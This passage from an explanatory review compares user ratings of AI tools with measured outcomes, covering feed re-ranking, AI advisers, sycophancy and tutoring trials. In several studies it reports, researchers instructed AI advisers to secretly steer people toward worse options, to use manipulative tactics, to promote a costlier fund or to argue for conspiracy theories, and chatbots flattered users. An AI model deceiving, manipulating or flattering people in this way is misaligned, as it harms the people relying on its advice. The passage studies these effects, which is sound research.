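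A chronological feed removes algorithmic ranking but still shows hostile posts from accounts the user follows. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much of this hostile content people saw. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For one group, the extension moved political posts expressing at least four of these attitudes far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it added such posts to another group's feeds. The study included 1,256 people in summer 2024 and lasted ten days, including three days without any changes.

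People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, reported anger fell by about five points out of 100 with fewer hostile posts and rose by about five with more. But when the researchers asked afterwards about the whole week, they found no significant difference in emotions, so any relief may have lasted only while people were looking at the feed.

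The researchers found no significant effect on engagement and suggest that any real effect would be small, but the study didn't have enough participants to rule out a larger one. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. If real, this drop of more than a third would matter to a platform.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

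Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested re-ranking for longer and on more platforms. They chose three ranking algorithms, or rankers, through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 volunteers to one of the five or to a control group. A browser extension altered the volunteers' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit during a six-month study around the 2024 presidential election.

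Two of the rankers only changed the order of posts and comments. *Uprank Bridging* moved up those showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down those containing insults, threats or moral outrage. Under these two rankers, the average item moved by about 30% of the length of the list.

The other three brought in new posts. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, often with surprising posts, such as one showing a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. It scored each post for both groups and used the lower score, so it could accept a post that scored 3 with both but would reject one that scored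 5 with one and 1 with the other. *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

The table compares each ranker with the control group. The first two result columns are in standard deviations and the rest are in minutes a day. Asterisks mark statistically significant results at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
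|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankers, affective polarisation, or how much more people like their own party than the other one, fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between the two parties averaged about 40 degrees on the 100-degree scale, and the rankers narrowed it by 1.5 degrees, though this result alone just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Stray and colleagues compare this reduction with an average rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy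 with the other party or support for political violence.

They report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking was not already keeping people on the site for as long as possible, and that a platform can sometimes reduce hostility without losing use. However, the published tables give almost the same changes in time for all five rankers together as for the two bridging rankers alone. This is probably an error, since *Diverse Approval* reduced time on X by half a minute. A simple average of the five rankers gives smaller changes of −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

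### A better feed that people like less

In this experiment, users' reports of their experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. This runs against the hope behind much of the case against engagement, that people would enjoy a better feed more even if they used it less. The measure combines answers to four questions about the previous two weeks: whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Stray and colleagues describe the result in one place as more negative experiences and in another as fewer positive ones, but the combined measure can't show which of these happened.

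*Add News* had the largest estimated effect on polarisation and the largest fall in users' reported experience. This may be because news is often upsetting, or because people dislike posts from accounts they never chose to follow. The researchers also suggest that some rankers removed political posts that users valued. That could apply to *Challenging Stereotypes*, but *Add News* removed nothing, and *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts without a detectable fall in experience. *Diverse Approval* selected posts for their appeal to both sides, but it did not measurably improve people's experience and it reduced their time on X.

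*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* avoided this trade-off, reducing polarisation by about as much as *Add News* with no detectable fall in users' experience. Platforms that want less hostility may therefore do better to reorder the content people have chosen than to add other content, although a comparison of five rankers can't establish this as a general rule.

The lack of an effect on well-being is not very surprising. The results are compatible with an average change of up to about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Giving up Facebook altogether improved mood by only 0.06 to 0.09, so a rearranged feed could hardly have done much more. The extension also reached only a small part of people's use, because it worked on computers but not in phone apps. It recorded about eight and a half minutes a day across the three platforms, while half the participants said they spent more than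 90 minutes a day on social media.

Few people stayed for the whole study. The team screened more than 250,000 people to find enough who used social media on a computer and would install the extension. Of the 17,095 who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 completed the last survey, three to four months after the rankers started. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But those who remained may have been unusually patient or interested in the payment, and 62% leaned towards the Democrats. The effect on polarisation was too small to detect among people who had not been using X on their computers before the rankers started.

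A person who feels less hostile may be a better neighbour or citizen, but much of that benefit goes to other people, so even a larger effect on polarisation would not show that the feed was better for its users. By contrast, people who left Facebook in the 2018 deactivation experiment felt better but knew less about the news, which is a loss to others if it leads to less informed voting. Researchers could learn more about the value to users by asking what payment they would want to keep their new ranking or give it up, as a similar question was part of the deactivation experiment. Stray and colleagues did not ask this, so we cannot rule out that some participants found *Add News* less pleasant but still thought it worth having.

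## Experiments that compare ratings of advice with its quality

To test whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers need a decision where they already know the better option. They need to have people rate the adviser and separately record what those people choose. They also need a comparison group that gets neutral advice or none, because some people would choose badly even without bad advice. Liang and colleagues' shopping simulation met these three conditions, but a language model played the customers. Most experiments with real people don't meet all three.

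### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closest to the full design. A revised version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. They gave 233 people three imaginary decisions each, either financial ones, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. The worse financial options included a product that didn't exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. The worse emotional options were avoiding the problem, venting without reflection and blaming oneself.

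Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser and rated them again. One adviser was neutral, and a second had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes these instructions as a scoring rule that gave the adviser 100 points if the user ended up with the promoted option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. A third adviser had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt.

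According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the published results, the hidden aim made people more likely to prefer a worse option, by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The odds of preferring a worse option rose five- to eightfold. This does not mean that people chose badly five to eight times more often, as The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* reported. If 40% of people would prefer a worse option after neutral advice, multiplying the odds by five raises that share to 77%, which is less than double.

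| Adviser | Called helpful (financial) | Called helpful (emotional) | Mentioned ulterior motives (financial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% | 0% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% | 13.2% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% |

The ratings were somewhat informative. In the financial scenarios, fewer people called the misaligned advisers helpful, and some mentioned suspicions without being asked. But in the emotional scenarios, the adviser with only a hidden aim was rated about as highly as the neutral one. The tactics lowered the ratings and made people more suspicious without reliably changing more decisions. A company that dropped its lowest-rated adviser would therefore remove the one that used the tactics and might keep the one with only a hidden aim. With only about 40 people in each group, small differences between the ratings could easily be due to chance.

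The experiment shows that ratings can fail to reflect harm, but not that optimizing advice for ratings causes harm, because the researchers wrote the harmful aim themselves and never trained an adviser on participants' responses. Evidence that it does comes from training experiments such as the shopping simulation. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so participants may have taken less care than they would with their own money.

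A larger experiment by Joshua Greubel, Henrik Guhling and Fabian Herweg shows why people have trouble noticing such advice. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that 3,700 people made six contributions to a savings plan and chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund deducted a small commission from each contribution and kept 9% of the savings at the end. The other charged three times the commission but kept only 3% at the end.

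The choice looks like a gamble on the market, but it isn't. Suppose the commissions are £1 and £3, and someone contributes £*x* each time. If *G* stands for all the growth in the index, the two funds pay

first fund = 0.91 × (*x* − 1) × *G*

second fund = 0.97 × (*x* − 3) × *G*

*G* appears in both, so it can't affect which fund is better. The first fund is better if *x* is below about £33, and the second is better if *x* is above that.

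Without advice, 64% of people chose the better fund. A chatbot secretly instructed to promote the better fund raised this to 87%, and one secretly instructed to promote the worse fund cut it to 34%. A coin flip decided which fund the chatbot promoted, so on average about 60% of advised people chose correctly, slightly fewer than with no advice. When asked neutrally, the model picked the better fund 99% of the time. People who can't work out the answer alone can't easily check the advice either, so their ratings would be a poor guide to its quality.

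Warning participants did not help. In another version, they knew that the chatbot belonged to a bank and that someone playing the bank would earn money from their choice. When this chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35% of participants chose the better one, compared with 49% for human advisers on commission. A language model rated the transcripts for persuasiveness, giving the chatbot 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. This difference accounted for most of the gap in participants' choices.

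### Wrong answers and confidence

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested advice that was wrong by accident. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always answer "I don't know". The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model they used got almost every answer wrong.

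In the first two experiments, people without AI answered "I don't know" 36% and 44% of the time. When people could ask the AI, these figures fell to 6% and 3%. The next two experiments also varied whether participants had money at stake. If they did, they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
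|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pair, first | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second pair, first | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Second pair, second | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Second pair, second | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate, partly because they asked for advice less often. In the first of these experiments, requests fell from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six questions. But payment did little to bring back "I don't know" answers, even when the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question. In the fifth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, payment still doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%, so people must have ignored more of the advice.

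People who could use AI were less accurate but more confident. Without payment, their average confidence was 75.9, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. This high confidence explains why the money had so little effect on guessing. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who feels about 75% sure should answer. The average participant with AI and money at stake would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, while someone who said "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

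The participants didn't rate the AI, but a company might count their requests and confidence as approval. By those measures, a tool that was almost always wrong did very well. However, the researchers picked the questions to produce errors, so the study measures how people respond to bad answers but not how often they receive them. Some stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the questions correctly, although every model the team tried failed on the hardest one. People without AI got only about 28% right, so copying an AI's answers would help if the AI was right more often than that.

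### Likeable advisers and pension portfolios

Users can also be more satisfied with the worse of two advisers when both are meant to help. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 people played investors described in short stories, such as someone who wants steady income from well-established companies. A chatbot asked about their preferences, then discussed several companies with them one at a time. A financial expert had scored each company from 0 to 3 by how many of the investor's three criteria it met. The adviser was judged by how closely each participant's final ranking of the companies matched the expert's.

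Some participants compared two advisers with different personalities. They were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and felt more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice than the conscientious one. The researchers had also instructed the extroverted adviser to be low in conscientiousness, so its friendliness may not have made the advice worse. The result is evidence that people either failed to notice the difference in quality or cared more about the conversation. But it comes from only part of a small sample, and people may judge advice more carefully when it concerns their own savings.

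Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied people with more experience of the decision. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, aggressive or conservative, and could revise their own.

About 81% of people changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. For example, if the aggressive portfolio had put 70% into risky funds and the conservative one 20%, the groups would have ended up about 18 percentage points apart. A short explanation of the reasoning did not detectably change how much of the advice people followed.

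The group that got aggressive advice took more risk for a higher expected return, and its Sharpe ratio was not detectably different. The Sharpe ratio is the expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility. A portfolio with 3% extra return and 10% volatility scores 0.3, and so does one with 6% and 20%. Which is better depends on how much risk the person can bear. A service that counted accepted advice would record a good result here, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the risk suited the person. Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show whether either recommendation was better than none.

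### Preferring control to results

In some tasks, people may understand the quality of the help and still prefer something else. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the colours. For instance, someone who values red chips at 10 cents and green ones at 50 gains 80 cents by swapping seven red for three green. The researchers added up these gains to get the group's surplus.

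Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on moves the player had drafted, and a Delegate acted for the player. The same language model powered all three, and when playing alone it traded better than people did. Players could decline the help on any turn.

Forty-four percent of participants preferred the Advisor and only 19% preferred the Delegate, yet only access to the Delegate significantly raised the group's surplus. In every version, the AI's proposals created more value than the players' own. But people with the Advisor or the Coach often changed or ignored the AI's proposals, which Zhu and colleagues call a human filter.

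The players who preferred the Advisor may have been right about their own interests. Much of the Delegate's benefit went to other people, since players who weren't using it gained 21.6% more surplus when others used it. There was only suggestive evidence that delegating helped the person who did it. People may also value making their own decisions. In another game, *Human–AI collaboration* found that productivity did not strongly predict which AI partners people preferred, and that they liked partners that left them something meaningful to do. Ratings based on such preferences can be reasonable and still be a poor measure of how much value a tool creates.

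### Flattering advice that brought people together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that ordinary AI advice can be biased towards the user and still be useful. The paper studies sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. A common worry is that sycophantic advice makes people more extreme by encouraging what they were already inclined to do.

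Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, including dividing savings between investments, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. The set came from earlier research, so the researchers couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result. Participants said which way they were leaning before they knew whether they would get help. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

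The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Yet among people with opposite leanings, those who used it made decisions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Decisions converged to at least a marginally significant degree in ten tasks and moved apart in one. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82.3% expected AI advice to push people apart.

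Convergence is not always an improvement. Two people may have good reasons to give different amounts to a stranger, and advice that brings those amounts closer could just be replacing their values with an average. But in tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by a small amount, 0.12 standard deviations. This is the clearest sign in the study that the advice benefited people. Participants also felt more confident in their decisions, but given the results from the film questions, confidence alone would be weak evidence of a benefit.

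The more sycophantic chatbot reduced disagreement between people less than the ordinary one did. It was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user than one that didn't, compared with 29 points for the ordinary chatbot. Sycophancy made the advice less useful in this experiment, but people who used the more sycophantic chatbot still disagreed no more than people who had no chatbot.

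### Better liked, with donations unchanged

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared advice from GPT-5.5 with advice from other people. Some of the 572 participants served as advisers. The rest decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with a human adviser, and some had no discussion.

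People rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers for trustworthiness, persuasiveness and quality of advice, and slightly more than that for rationality. The AI was also more sycophantic, as the researchers judged that it affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. But average donations did not differ significantly between any of the groups, at £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

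One explanation is that the AI and the humans recommended almost the same amounts, on average £36.70 and £35.90 when they named an amount. The AI seems to have adapted to the people it was talking to. When the researchers asked the same model how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. An adviser that adapts this much to users is less able to change their minds.

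This is weaker evidence that the advice was harmless than the headline result suggests. Judging from the reported statistics, the data are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by about £10 compared with no advice, or raising them by about £1. The study measures approval and influence separately, but it can't measure whether anyone got good advice, because no donation amount is correct. The human advisers were also ordinary participants who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. The AI's higher ratings show that people liked it more than a stranger making a modest effort, but they don't show whether people would like it more than a friend or a professional.

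### Do people prefer sycophantic advice?

If users reward flattery, a company that trains its chatbot on their ratings will get more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether users do by asking people how useful and enjoyable each chatbot was and whether they wanted to use it again, a choice that could affect what they got later. The more sycophantic chatbot did worse on all three measures, though the difference in reuse was only marginally significant. The researchers also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models. The experiment's ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

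Other evidence suggests that people do like agreement. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a 2026 *Science* study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Participants who received sycophantic advice about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise, and they liked the advice. In Maier and colleagues' study, participants who thought their adviser agreed with them more also thought it less manipulative, whether it was an AI or a human. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that agreement can make people less suspicious of an adviser.

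These results may be compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a less sycophantic chatbot, so they can't tell whether people would have preferred one, but they suggest that existing models may already offer close to the amount of validation users like best. In that case, ratings would stop companies from adding much more flattery but would also discourage them from reducing it. What users want probably also depends on the subject. Someone forecasting the stock market wants an accurate forecast, while someone who has just argued with a partner may mostly want to hear that the partner was wrong.

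The two sides also used different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the *Science* study compared sycophantic AI with AI designed not to be sycophantic, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better without AI. Maier and colleagues add that the study's examples of human advice came mostly from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative, so human advice in general may be more agreeable than the study suggests. Their own experiment avoided this problem and still found the AI more sycophantic than human advisers.

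People can prefer a misleading adviser even when they have no firm opinion for it to agree with. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. Participants rated an AI that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative than one that argued against it, so a company choosing between the two by these ratings would have picked the one spreading false beliefs.

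### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the advice contained. The film answers held almost no true information, so relying on them could only hurt. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot flattered people but also gave them useful information. Decisions converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that convergence depended on how long people spent chatting, so the benefit probably didn't come from extra time to think.

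The advisers also had different aims. Sabour and colleagues, Greubel's team and Costello and colleagues all instructed an AI to mislead people, at least some of the time, and it succeeded. Maier and colleagues only asked for advice, and donations hardly changed. AI can influence donations when that is its aim. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI trying to raise money for Save the Children was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The experiments with hidden aims show what could happen if a company or a training process gave an adviser the wrong goal, but they can't show how often that happens.

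Users may also correct for flattery, as they might with a salesperson. Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest. One initially plans to invest $70 and the other $30. The AI's best estimate is $50 for both, but it shifts its recommendation towards each user's plan by an amount called the tilt. Each user reverses the tilt they expect, then chooses the amount halfway between the result and their original plan.

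| Actual tilt | Tilt that users expect | AI's recommendations | Final decisions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $60 and $40 | $60 and $40 | $20 |
| $10 | $0 | $60 and $40 | $65 and $35 | $30 |
| $30 | $10 | $80 and $20 | $70 and $30 | $40 |
| $40 | $10 | $90 and $10 | $75 and $25 | $50 |

The gap starts at $40. If users give the advice a weight of *w*, it ends at

(1 − *w*) × starting gap + 2*w* × (actual tilt − expected tilt)

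When users expect exactly the tilt they get, the amount of flattery makes no difference. Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model with this property and use it to explain why people converged less when a chatbot was more sycophantic than they were used to. Convergence alone doesn't prove that people discount flattery, because even users who expect none move closer together if the tilt is small, as in the second row. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which is better evidence of discounting because they may have learned what to expect. But frequent users may differ from other people in other ways.

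Users who discount an adviser's claims still can't recover information that the adviser leaves out. In the economic model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, an AI that aims partly to please users gives messages that depend less on the facts. Sophisticated users correct for the predictable bias but still learn less. For example, if an adviser calls both good and mediocre business plans promising, an experienced client will discount the word but still won't know which kind of plan they have. Users also have to find out that the bias exists. People in the savings experiment knew about the bank's interest, but they couldn't tell whether it favoured the better fund or the worse one.

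How much people defer also varies with the situation. The pension savers followed only part of the advice, but in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, experts went along with an AI agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time.

Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions, but many people now consult the same assistant for years. Repeated use could teach them to discount flattery, especially if they see how the advice turned out. It could also make them stop checking the advice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 140,000 prompts from 52 people who shared their chat histories, and found that over time they more often treated the AI as an authority on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a relationship. Many participants hadn't realised how often they did this and were unhappy when they saw the analysis,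 though they may have been reacting partly to the unflattering way the researchers described their behaviour. Ratings of single conversations would miss this kind of dissatisfaction, because people can be satisfied with every conversation and still dislike how much they have come to rely on the AI.

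## Trials with students and professionals

A withdrawal test measures what people can do once AI help is gone. It needs a comparison group that practised without AI, because most people improve with practice. A student who practised with an assistant can do better than last week and still have learned less than they would have without it.

Studies of professionals more often compare perceived and measured benefits. Researchers randomly assign when people may use AI, measure the results, and ask how much they think it helped. If someone believes that AI cut their working time by 20% when the actual reduction was 5%, they have overestimated the benefit by 15 percentage points. A company that judges its tools by users' opinions would make the same error. Neither design can replace the other, because a person may be right that a tool makes them faster but not notice that they are forgetting how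 to work without it.

### A maths assistant with and without guardrails

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a withdrawal test with about 1,000 high-school students. Some students practised maths problems with a plain assistant based on GPT-4, which would give full answers. Others used a guarded tutor based on the same model, which was instructed to give hints instead of answers and was given material that teachers had prepared for each problem. A third group practised without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

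| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Unaided exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

*CauProphet* (2026), a paper on AI agents, reanalysed the data and reports practice gains of 13.7 and 36.1 points out of 100. Together, the two sets of figures imply that students without AI scored only about 28 in practice. The problems were hard, so a tool that supplied answers could raise scores a lot.

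Students did better in practice with either assistant, but those who had used the plain one did worse on the exam than students who had practiced without an assistant. A school that looked only at practice would have missed this harm. Bastani and colleagues attribute it to students getting solutions from the plain assistant without working through the steps they would need later.

Students with the plain assistant did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam than the others, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better, although they hadn't. The guardrails prevented the loss of learning but did not correct students' overestimate of how much the AI had helped. A company that compared the two products by asking students what they had learned would probably have chosen the better one, but it would also have believed that it raised exam scores.

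The exam came soon after the practice, so the trial can't show whether the deficit would have lasted until the end of the year. Students who knew their marks depended on an unaided exam might also have learned to use the plain assistant more carefully.

### Tutoring that improved later results

Later trials have found that AI tutors can produce gains as well as avoid harm. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The pupils worked through short units on Eedi, an online maths platform. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform either showed a hint written in advance for that mistake or opened a chat with a tutor. The tutor, chosen at random, was either a human working alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked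 each of LearnLM's messages and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

| Result | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any question right on the same topic after help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

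The first row shows a lead of 26 percentage points for human tutors over hints, but pupils should be able to answer a question they have just discussed with a tutor. The lead was only 4.5 points on the first question of the next unit, which pupils attempted before getting any help. Success during the help again overstated what pupils could do afterwards.

Pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 points better on the next unit than pupils tutored by humans. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so there may be no difference, though the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. The pupils did not sit a later exam.

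The supervisors' edits show how learning and approval can conflict in a lesson. They sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged and found only five factual errors among 3,617. Pacing was the most common reason for edits, accounting for 44% of them, because LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain their reasoning after they had lost patience. One tutor described a typical reaction as "Can I go now?" An AI tutor trained on pupils' ratings might learn to stop asking such questions too early, but ignoring pupils' frustration might make them give up on the lesson. The supervisors balanced these risks themselves, so the results don't show how LearnLM would do alone. The pupils' ratings don't resolve this either, because only 27 pupils answered the final survey.

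Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, measured learning over whole terms. Their trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, including coaches that answered questions with questions, tutors for exam practice, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term. They then compared how each class's exam results had changed from earlier years. Students took the exams without AI, mostly on paper.

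Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers counted each class equally and by 0.32 when they counted each student equally. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% interval for that estimate is 0.02 to 0.51, so the true gain could be negligible, large or anything in between.

Standard course evaluations did not show the improvement. Satisfaction changed by −0.10 standard deviations and engagement by −0.05, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. A university that relied on these measures would have seen no reason to keep the tools. In a separate survey about the AI itself, 16 times as many students said it had improved the course as said it had made it worse, though only 2,019 of the 4,898 students who received the survey replied. The high-school students had failed to notice a loss, so approval can mislead in either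 direction. It also depends heavily on what students are asked.

Li and colleagues attribute their result to instructors, who know their students better than a central designer does. But most of the instructors also made students attempt problems and explain their reasoning before giving answers, and that may matter more than who designed the tool. The guarded tutor in the high-school study led by Hamsa Bastani, one of Li's coauthors, did something similar with teachers' help and produced no gain, though students used it for far less time. Students in the comparison classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, so part of the gain could come from replacing a worse way of using AI. The trial was too small to compare designs. One informative experiment would be to give an instructor's successful tool to other classes whose instructors had no part in making it.

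### Learning at work

AI may also keep professionals from learning new skills on the job. Anthropic tested this in a randomised trial published in January 2026, in which 52 mostly junior software developers completed a task with a programming library they didn't know. Those who could use AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill developers need to supervise AI.

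In Anthropic's randomized coding study, giving developers access to AI and letting them use it as they liked lowered their average score. UT Austin's *What Anthropic's Coding Study Should Make Every IT Leader Think Twice* concludes that how developers interact with AI, not whether they use it, determines what they learn. The random assignment doesn't establish this, because the developers chose how to use the AI. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored much better than those who had it write everything, but they may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

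*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a paper from April 2026, reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as maths and reading comprehension. Participants who lost access to AI help after about ten minutes went on to solve fewer problems and give up more often than people who had never had it.

Ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to do fractions. More likely, people had become used to quick answers or resented losing a tool halfway through. This makes other withdrawal tests harder to interpret, because a low score right after the AI is removed may reflect reduced effort as well as reduced ability. Testing people again a day later would help separate the two. If the deficit had gone, a company could worry less about lost skills, but it would still have a problem if employees gave up whenever the system was down.

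The trials that found harm mostly let people get complete answers on request, while those that found no harm, or found gains, mostly used tools that made people do some of the work first. Designers have applied the same idea in interfaces that prompt users to reason before they see advice.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Experienced professionals already have skills that they could lose. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI analyses the video during the procedure and marks possible growths. Doctors then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

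The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. In unaided procedures, the rate fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the change. They may have come to rely on the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them.

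This study resembles a withdrawal test, but it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first), so doctors may have been more rushed. The procedures with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier unaided rate. If the AI helps at all, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that conditions for detecting them had worsened. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but this adjustment doesn't account for differences in workload or in why patients came.

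The study is a good reason to run a trial but weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose by using AI. Hospitals could give AI to a randomly chosen group of doctors for several months, then have every doctor in the trial work without it. The year-long study of cancer specialists that Denton and colleagues cite also reported a loss of expertise, which makes such a trial more urgent.

### Patients' ratings and medical accuracy

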